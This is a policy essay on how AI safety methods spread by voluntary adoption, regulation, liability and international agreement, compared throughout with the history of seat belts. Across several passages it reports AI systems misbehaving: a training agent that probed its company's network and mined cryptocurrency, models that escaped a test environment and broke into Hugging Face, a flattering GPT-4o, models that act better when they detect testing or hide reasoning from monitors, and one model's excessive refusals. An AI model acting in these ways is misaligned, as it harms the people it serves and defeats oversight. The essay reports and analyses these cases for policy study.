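The method that spread most easily was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to do whatever that model scored highly. The researchers wanted to train systems on goals that nobody could write as a formula.

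Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of the language model GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Human judges preferred a small model's answers after this training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The trained models did worse on some standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

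In terms of the adoption condition, the method increased sales a lot and cost little to build in. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT later that year. Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all described using it or something similar, though no law required them to.

They were mostly paying for helpfulness, though, and a model that people like isn't always safe. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, the company told the Future of Life Institute for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. One of the experts argued that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, came from models that were arguably too eager to please or obey.

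### A filter with a measured cost

Constitutional classifiers are a better test of voluntary adoption, because they do little for an ordinary customer. They are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block conversations about, for example, making biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from what it calls a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

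*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first published version of the method added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The paper called the method practically viable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that these drawbacks had limited its use.

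The newer version saves money by sending only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A simple formula called a linear probe can estimate from these numbers whether a conversation is turning dangerous, with almost no extra computation. When Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single trick that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

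The first system increased computing power use by 23.7 per cent. An intermediate version added about 1.5 times as much, and the new system adds a fortieth of what the intermediate version did. The new system's increase is therefore roughly 23.7 × 1.5/40, or 0.9 per cent, close to the 1 per cent that Anthropic gives. Research cut the extra computing power needed for this safety method by a factor of about 25 in a year.

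Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without waiting for the cheaper version. It could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make weapons, and its voluntary safety policy called for stronger protection in that case. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes pay for a method that mainly protects outsiders, but weaker evidence about what other developers will do. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team works on classifiers, and OpenAI gives away models that check text against a policy the user writes. The general idea has evidently spread, but neither example shows a competitor copying Anthropic's design.

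### Watermarks

A watermark or label on an AI-generated image helps strangers who might otherwise mistake it for a photograph, but it does little for the person who made the image, who may well prefer no label.

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before European rules on marking their output were due to apply. They made at least two images with each generator, one of "A PhD student" and one obvious fake of a real person or place. They then searched the image files for hidden marks and the providers' documents for mentions of them. The table groups their results by how each provider got its model.

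| Provider | Systems tested | With a hidden mark | Of these, only in some images | With a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Reaches another company's model over the internet | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sells another developer's model under its own name | 15 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 5 | 9 |

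Most companies that build their own image models mark their output, and they have their own reasons to do so. Models get worse when they train on AI-generated images, so developers benefit from being able to recognise them. Several of these companies also run social media or search services that could face liability for harmful fakes.

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models anyone can download, provide free software for adding an invisible watermark, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in many of the products built on those models. Of the 19 systems with hidden marks, 12 used a note in the image file's metadata, which is easy to delete and which social media sites often remove automatically.

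Visible labels did worse. Five of the nine systems that added one let users remove it by ticking a box or moving to a paid plan.

Text is harder to mark than images. Google marks the text its Gemini models write by slightly steering their choice of words. OpenAI has developed a text watermark but hasn't released it. The company worries that people could get round the watermark, and that it would stigmatise those who use AI because English isn't their first language. Those concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI may also have a commercial reason to hold the watermark back, because its customers may not want anyone to know they used ChatGPT.

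### Borrowing from other developers

The most direct test of free sharing is whether organisations use what others have published, and some clearly do. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the same open standard for labelling images, C2PA, in products from OpenAI, Adobe, Microsoft, Runway and the French company Mistral. Google DeepMind based the security levels in its safety framework on work by the research institute RAND. Anthropic's probes, which need little computing power, build on methods that other researchers published, in some cases a decade earlier.

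AI developers have also borrowed the idea of a safety framework, a document in which a developer lists dangerous abilities to test for and says what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first well-known one in 2023. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review by a large group of experts, at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. A framework costs little to write, but this growth was only partly voluntary, because by then new laws in California and Europe were about to require something similar.

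The use of free testing tools is harder to track. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, software for running tests on models, and Anthropic gives away Petri, which uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour. Outsiders can't tell from a finished product whether its developer used either tool. A developer could use Petri every day without reporting it, or mention it in a report after using it only once.

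Another shared practice is to be careful about penalizing a model's reasoning in training. Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and a monitor can check this reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI advises caution because a model may learn to hide suspicious reasoning if training punishes it. Both OpenAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they support the principle. OpenAI later discovered that, despite its own advice, it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models it had released. It fixed the fault and found no clear sign of damage.

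### What companies promised the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary promises from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and watermarking. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

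The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Members may have scored higher because they take safety more seriously, but they are also mostly the companies that build the most advanced models, and several of the promises were not well suited to companies that mainly use other people's models.

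The scores for particular promises fit the adoption condition quite well. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every kind of risk the promise named. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67.) A low score here may just mean that a company keeps its defences private, since describing them in detail would help thieves.

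Watermarking had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no images or audio and received full scores automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which is consistent with what Rijsbosch and colleagues found for providers that run their own models. The audit covered only companies that had made promises, which excluded the makers of the small apps where watermarks were rare.

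Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company that already tested its models in 2022 would score as well as one that started testing at the White House's request.

### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and also covers Chinese and European companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they specialise in. The institute averaged the grades into a score, where 4 is an A and 2 is a C. The table shows each company's score alongside three practices from the institute's evidence.

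| Company | Score | Published safety framework | Marks its text as AI-written | Best model free to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | None found | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | None found | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Required by Chinese rules | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | Required by Chinese rules | No |
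| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | None found | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Required by Chinese rules | Yes |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | None found | Yes |

The column on text comes closest to a comparison between places with and without a mandate. Of the six companies outside China, only Google marks its text. The institute credits all three Chinese companies with doing so, but it relied on the rules and on reports of enforcement, and seems not to have tested their output.

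The experts found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. More companies may soon arrange such reviews, though not voluntarily. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White House body gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

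*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It concludes that most of their developers share little information about safety or testing.

The institute is not a neutral judge. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share that concern (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The grades also combine what companies do with what they say about policy and how they treat whistleblowers. I would put more weight on the individual findings than on whether a company got a C or a D.

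A more basic weakness of audits like these is that they treat any practice a company doesn't disclose as one it doesn't follow. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and all four are in the bottom half of the table. They may follow fewer safety practices or just disclose fewer of them. Audits can also overrate a company that publishes a long framework but follows it loosely.

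For xAI, the evidence from documents and the evidence from products conflict. The institute found no marking of xAI's images in 2026, but Rijsbosch and colleagues had found a label in the image files' metadata a year earlier. Either xAI dropped the label or the institute missed it. The problem may be growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

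### Chinese and American models

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent. The centre had some reason to want this result, because the American government sees China as its main rival in AI, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

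Newer tests suggest that the company matters more than the country. The Future of Life Institute collected results from two unofficial sources, Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. A perfect score on Stanford's general safety test is 1. The other test measures how poorly AI agents resist manipulation, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Developer's country | General safety | Failures under attack |
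|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | China | 0.98 | No score |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | US | 0.97 | 41.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | US | 0.96 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | US | 0.87 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | US | 0.87 | 90.1 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | China | 0.81 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 0.80 | 90.9 |
| Mistral Large | France | 0.67 | 90.9 |

Alibaba's model did slightly better than any American model on the general test, which involved little effort to break the models. The second test, which measured how they held up under attack, separates the companies much more clearly. xAI's Grok matched Gemini on the general test but did far worse than Gemini under attack, about as badly as DeepSeek's model. Most developers now seem to build in basic refusals, but far fewer seem to have added defences that survive an attack.

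A model can also score high by refusing too much. GLM-5.1 had the highest score, 0.94, on a test of whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies. But it scored only 0.46 on a test that also checks whether models answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Every other model scored at least 0.75 on that test. Customers may dislike excessive refusals about as much as drivers disliked the seat belt interlock.

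### Inside the company and out of its hands

Most published evidence concerns the version of a model that the public uses. Before release, a company's own staff may use the model for weeks, often with access to valuable code and computers. OpenAI was the only company that told the institute how outside testing relates to this internal use. It said that outsiders finished testing only after some period of broad use within the company. The testers' findings therefore came too late to protect against problems during that period.

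Alibaba has reported that an agent called ROME, while in training, began probing the company's network and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. A firewall detected this before the researchers did. Alibaba would have wanted a firewall anyway to keep out intruders, so in this case ordinary commercial security also served as a safety method.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't ensure that its safety methods stay on. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download their best models, and the institute found no protection in them against users who retrain the model to remove its refusals. Meta, xAI and Alibaba have released older or smaller models on the same terms. The download doesn't include filters that run on the developer's own computers, so the new owner has to install and pay for one.

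Mistral objects that the institute's approach penalises open models. It told Axios that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everybody is also a risk, which is a serious argument for open models. Mistral also said that businesses can build in the controls their own work requires. This is less convincing as an argument about safety methods, because it resembles the New York law of the early 1960s that required anchorages but left the belts to the owner. Careful businesses will add the controls, but someone who wants a model for fraud won't.

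### Promises that developers took back

Four of the leading developers have weakened promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. The table is based on the Future of Life Institute's comparison of successive safety frameworks.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if its safety measures fall behind its models (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
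| OpenAI | Release only models with medium risk or less after safeguards | Halt at the critical level until it has specified safeguards, but perhaps adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without them (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | "Would" put development or release on hold | "May" do so, then no such commitment (2026) |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical level, and don't release at the high level | Develop or release "with mitigations" (2026) |

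When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, it argued that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that holding back regardless of what competitors did could be counterproductive. If a careful company stops, less careful ones may set the pace. In assurance game terms, Anthropic was saying it had little confidence its rivals would hold back too.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. A promise to pause regardless of what others do is useful only if the company keeps it when others continue. One of the institute's graders thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If each company's promise lets it relax when a rival does, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises.

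The companies continued other safety work. In its new policy, Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Meta added loss of control over AI to the risks it covers. The companies mainly gave up the commitment to accept delays, which are probably the greatest sacrifice a safety method can require in a race. Ford made a similar choice in 1956, when it kept selling seat belts but stopped promoting safety.

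By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing AI development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could check. Neither offered to go first, and antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree among themselves.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up a Pentagon contract when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model. So at least one developer has kept a voluntary limit when doing so cost it money, although it had recently dropped a broader one.

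## AI safety duties in law and between states

By December 2026 the European Union, China and three American states had passed laws on AI safety. China's rules on labelling AI-made content most resemble the equipment mandates that put belts in cars, because they require a specific measure. The laws on the most capable models let developers choose their own methods, and some require little more than that developers publish a plan and follow it. No published study has measured how much any of these laws changed what developers do.

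### What each law requires

| Law | In force | Main duties | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Mostly a result |
| EU AI Act, AI-made content | August 2026, or December for systems already on sale | Mark content so that software can detect it | A result |
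| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical incidents | A published plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California's | A published plan |
| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one | A particular method |

The EU's heaviest duties apply to models that could pose "systemic risks". The Commission presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to run up-to-date tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave, and to keep the model adequately secure. Apart from testing, almost every requirement is a result that developers must achieve. *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's guide to the Act, explains that the Act leaves technical solutions to industry standards and codes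 of practice.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into a voluntary code. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others must satisfy the Commission another way. The code lists filters, training models to refuse requests, and gradual release as examples of safeguards, but doesn't require any of them by name. The safeguards a developer chooses must withstand jailbreaks and retraining. The developer also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may release or use a model only if the model meets them.

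The code has firmer rules on evidence. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report with at least five random samples from each relevant test. The developer must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The developer normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This would be a large change if developers complied, because almost none of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had arranged a truly independent review.

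*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

California's SB 53 requires less. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

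Lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions from California's law after industry lobbying, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. New York's governor then signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law, and Illinois has since enacted a similar one.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, and California was still checking companies' compliance with its own law in autumn 2026.

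China's labelling rules are much more specific. Providers must add a visible or audible label to many kinds of AI-made content and a hidden label to the file's metadata, in a form set by a national standard. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn their users. A provider may leave off the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for six months.

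Some of these duties are closer to requiring carmakers to fit seat belts, and others to requiring people to wear them. China's rules do both, since providers must build in the labels and nobody may maliciously remove them. SB 53 is more like a law that requires each carmaker to publish a description of its belts and then fit them as described, however poor they are. The EU's code is closer to a wearing law, since safeguards have to work throughout a model's life. However, the Act doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so it's unclear how far the duties apply to a model that a company only ever uses internally.

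### Early effects

For its first year, the EU's law on advanced models resembled West Germany's belt law before it carried a fine. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business press. His complaint suggests that the duty to report serious incidents wasn't yet giving officials early warning, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke that duty.

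The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in yearly sales, 3 per cent is €600 million, which is more than most safety methods cost, while California's $1 million is less. But American drivers responded to their chance of being stopped, not to the size of the fine, and the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in Europe and had found the office very cooperative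 until then.

A change should be easiest to see in the marking of AI-made content. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking by the time the EU's rules on it took effect, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). OpenAI, one of the signatories, has extended its hidden marks from images to audio. It says it will extend them to text as standards mature, which would reverse its earlier reluctance, but it has not yet done so. It could also have taken these steps for reasons other than the EU rules.

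Rijsbosch and colleagues found hidden marks in 19 of 50 image generators before the rule took effect, which provides a good baseline. The deadline for systems already on sale passed only on 2 December 2026, and no one has published a repeat of the test. There is no baseline for China's labels.

The evidence on safety frameworks is also ambiguous. They spread rapidly in 2025, perhaps partly because laws were coming, but the number of frameworks can't show whether companies tested their models any better, and several frameworks became weaker in 2026.

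California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), probably because its definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. Wiener told Pho that settling for a narrower law than an earlier bill, which the governor had vetoed, was a mistake. The state opened an investigation anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

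OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have wanted to repair its reputation. A company that now expects to pay for better safeguards also gains if the law makes its competitors pay for them.

### The case against acting early

Requiring a specific method by law is risky while the method is still changing. If a legislature had required Anthropic's first published classifiers in early 2025, the rule might have kept developers from switching to the far cheaper design that appeared a year later, or at least given them less reason to look for one. Bohlin's belt, by contrast, was already close to its final form when American regulators required it.

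A law can also come before anyone knows how to comply with it. The EU asked its standards bodies to write detailed specifications by August 2025 for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. They missed the deadline, and the EU has postponed the rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Similarly, NHTSA's rule on automatic protection had a first deadline in 1972 but took real effect only in the late 1980s. In both cases, having an immature method delayed the rule rather than locking in a bad method.

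Rules burden small developers more because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on size. Suppose compliance takes ten people and €2 million a year. That is 0.01 per cent of sales for a company with €20 billion and 20 per cent for one with €10 million. Lawmakers have mostly responded with exemptions. SB 53 puts its main duties on large companies, and the EU's code lets smaller ones write shorter reports. These exemptions are risky because a small company with a dangerous model can do as much harm as a large one, and computing power gets cheaper every year.

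The seat belt interlock showed that a clumsy mandate can turn the public against a whole type of rule. But the visible resistance to AI laws has so far come more from companies and the White House than from annoyed users.

Supporters of early rules can reply that a law doesn't have to name a method. It can set a performance standard and allow any method that meets it. The EU's code takes this approach, and under it regulators are to recognise alternatives that work as well or better. This answers the objection about immature methods, but the law then depends on how well the test measures safety. FMVSS 208 left the design to the makers, who met it with shoulder straps that few people wore and later with air bags that could kill children. AI tests are less reliable than crash tests, because an AI model sometimes detects that it is being tested and may then behave better.

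Another reply is to require information first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the dilemma as a choice between entrenching ineffective policies by acting too soon and leaving people exposed by waiting. On this view, SB 53 is a way to collect evidence for later rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that compulsory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Sweden's belt approvals give this approach some historical support, but Swedish authorities tested the belts themselves, whereas California relies mainly on what developers disclose.

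The harm from waiting depends on how long unsafe products stay in use. A car built without a good seat belt stays on the road for 15 years or more. A developer can replace a model on its own computers within months, so a late rule can still cover nearly everything in use. But the developer can't replace open-weight models, because people keep their copies, so the case for acting early is stronger for models about to be released for download.

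### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Courts can require a safety method that no legislature has mentioned. Under American negligence law, a company that harms someone may have to pay if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary guides, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, therefore already carry legal weight. A victim's lawyer can present the guide as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

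A company can't defend itself just by pointing out that others in its industry didn't use a safety method either. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite, a court held a tugboat owner liable for lost cargo because the tugs had no working radio receivers to warn them of bad weather, even though few tugs carried them at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

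Hand later put the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it should prevent, or

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the reduction in the chance of an accident and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Take a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, and suppose that a filter would remove a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. The filter is then worth $20 million a year. At the 23.7 per cent that Anthropic's first classifiers added to running costs, it would be too expensive, but at the later version's 1 per cent it costs $10 million, and leaving it out would be negligent.

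Once somebody publishes a cheap method that works, other developers find it harder to argue in court that they had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. A gift like Volvo's can therefore put pressure on competitors that had no commercial reason to accept it.

This pressure is limited, and "legal force" is a slightly strong term for it, because a court may consider a voluntary guide but doesn't have to follow it. A jury also can't tell from a general guide to managing risk whether a developer should have used a particular filter. The victim has to show that the missing method would have prevented the harm, which is hard when the developer holds most of the records. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

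Kierans and colleagues suggest capping the liability of certified AI developers, as American nuclear law does for nuclear operators. The cap would reward developers for meeting a strict voluntary standard, but victims of the worst accidents, or taxpayers, would bear the losses above it.

A weak mandate can even remove existing liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by a woman injured in a 1987 Honda without an air bag. Under FMVSS 208, regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between kinds of automatic protection during the phase-in, and the court held that her claim under local negligence law would interfere with that choice. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a claim over a lap belt in the back of a minivan, because preserving carmakers' choice of belt there had not been an important aim for regulators. A federal AI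 law that required only a published plan and blocked state-law claims could leave developers with less reason to use safety methods than they have now.

### Agreements between competitors

Developers in an assurance game would use a costly method if they could rely on their rivals to use it too. An agreement could provide that assurance, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation including joint tests, reports of accidents, shared methods, pooled computing power and a joint pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause carries the most legal risk because it could count as an agreement to restrict output. Publishing a method, as Volvo is said to have done, requires no agreement.

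Felstead argues that the fear of a lawsuit can stop useful cooperation even if the companies would win. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, because people can say similar things without agreeing to anything. The suit could still make executives more careful about what they say to one another.

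Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The car industry's history gives good reason for their caution. In 1955 American car makers agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices for exhaust without royalties. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest of them and their trade association, alleging that they had used this arrangement to avoid competing over the devices and to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. If it was right, free sharing helped delay the use of these devices because it came with an understanding that no company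 would install them first. A safety agreement between AI developers should therefore be public and set a minimum that any of them may exceed. It would also help to involve a regulator, as NHTSA was involved in the pledge on automatic braking.

### How belt rules crossed borders

National belt rules affected foreign car makers through trade. FMVSS 208 applied to every new car sold in the United States, so a company in Germany or Japan had to meet it or give up the American market. In Europe, a UN agreement signed in Geneva in 1958 let governments share the work of testing.

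Countries that join the agreement choose which of its technical regulations to apply. Regulation 16, in force since December 1970, covers seat belts. In its main test, a laboratory straps a dummy to a sled and brings the sled to a stop from 50 km/h. With a three-point belt, the dummy's hips must move forward 80 to 200 millimetres and its chest 100 to 300 millimetres. A belt that passes gets an E mark with the approving country's number, and every other country that applies the regulation must accept the belt without retesting it.

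Regulation 16 made it easier for countries to require seat belts, because a government didn't have to invent a test and a manufacturer could sell one design in many countries. It did not itself make any country require belts or make anyone wear them. The United States stayed out of the 1958 agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own cars, but three-point belts became standard there too, under US rules.

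The EU's AI Act works through trade in the same way. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it covers DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as OpenAI. A developer can keep a model out of Europe, but then it loses European customers. The method works less well for open-weight models, since someone in Europe can download a copy that no company sold there.

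AI has no equivalent of Regulation 16 yet. A regulator can repeat a sled test and get much the same result, which holds for every belt made to that design. Governments have no safety test for AI models whose results are as repeatable or stay valid as long, so it would be rash for one government to accept another's approval without checking.

### States that build AI for their own use

These trade rules don't constrain a state that develops AI for its own army or intelligence services, because it doesn't need permission to sell its system abroad. It can also usually keep victims from suing. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company builds them. *Recital 24* explains that defence remains largely a matter for member states and that international law governs it. A model that a company sells to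 both hospitals and armies must still meet the Act's requirements for its civilian use, so some safeguards may carry over to the military version, though the army could ask for a version without them.

Government purchasing could help spread AI safety methods, as it helped bring in the collapsible steering column and the air bag. But this only works if the government wants the safeguard. The Pentagon used its buying power against safeguards when it demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model.

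Self-interest is more promising. The US Defense Department's medical advisers wanted belts in its vehicles as early as 1955 because crashes were injuring its own people. A general similarly has good reason to want an AI system that follows orders, can't be stolen and doesn't attack the wrong target. Methods for control and security might therefore spread to rival armies without being required, especially if they are free and don't slow the system down. Methods that protect foreigners or a state's own critics have no such appeal. Officials may also reject a useful method if they think a delay would let a rival get ahead.

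Common rules could help with that last problem. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes the United States, China and Russia. But its agreements aren't legally binding, and states seldom open military programmes to independent checks.

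Rivals may find it easier to begin with research. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall and colleagues judged topics by whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival the chance to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and ways to verify what another party is doing with AI may be suitable for cooperation. Verification matters most for the race between states, because a government that can check whether its rival is holding back has less reason to fear being the only one to do so.

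Under Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, the free AI safety methods that are safest to share with an adversary tend to be those that add nothing to a model's abilities. The adversary also has the least reason to use these methods. Training on human feedback, by contrast, spread quickly because it made models more useful, but that usefulness would also give a state reason to hesitate before teaching it to a rival.
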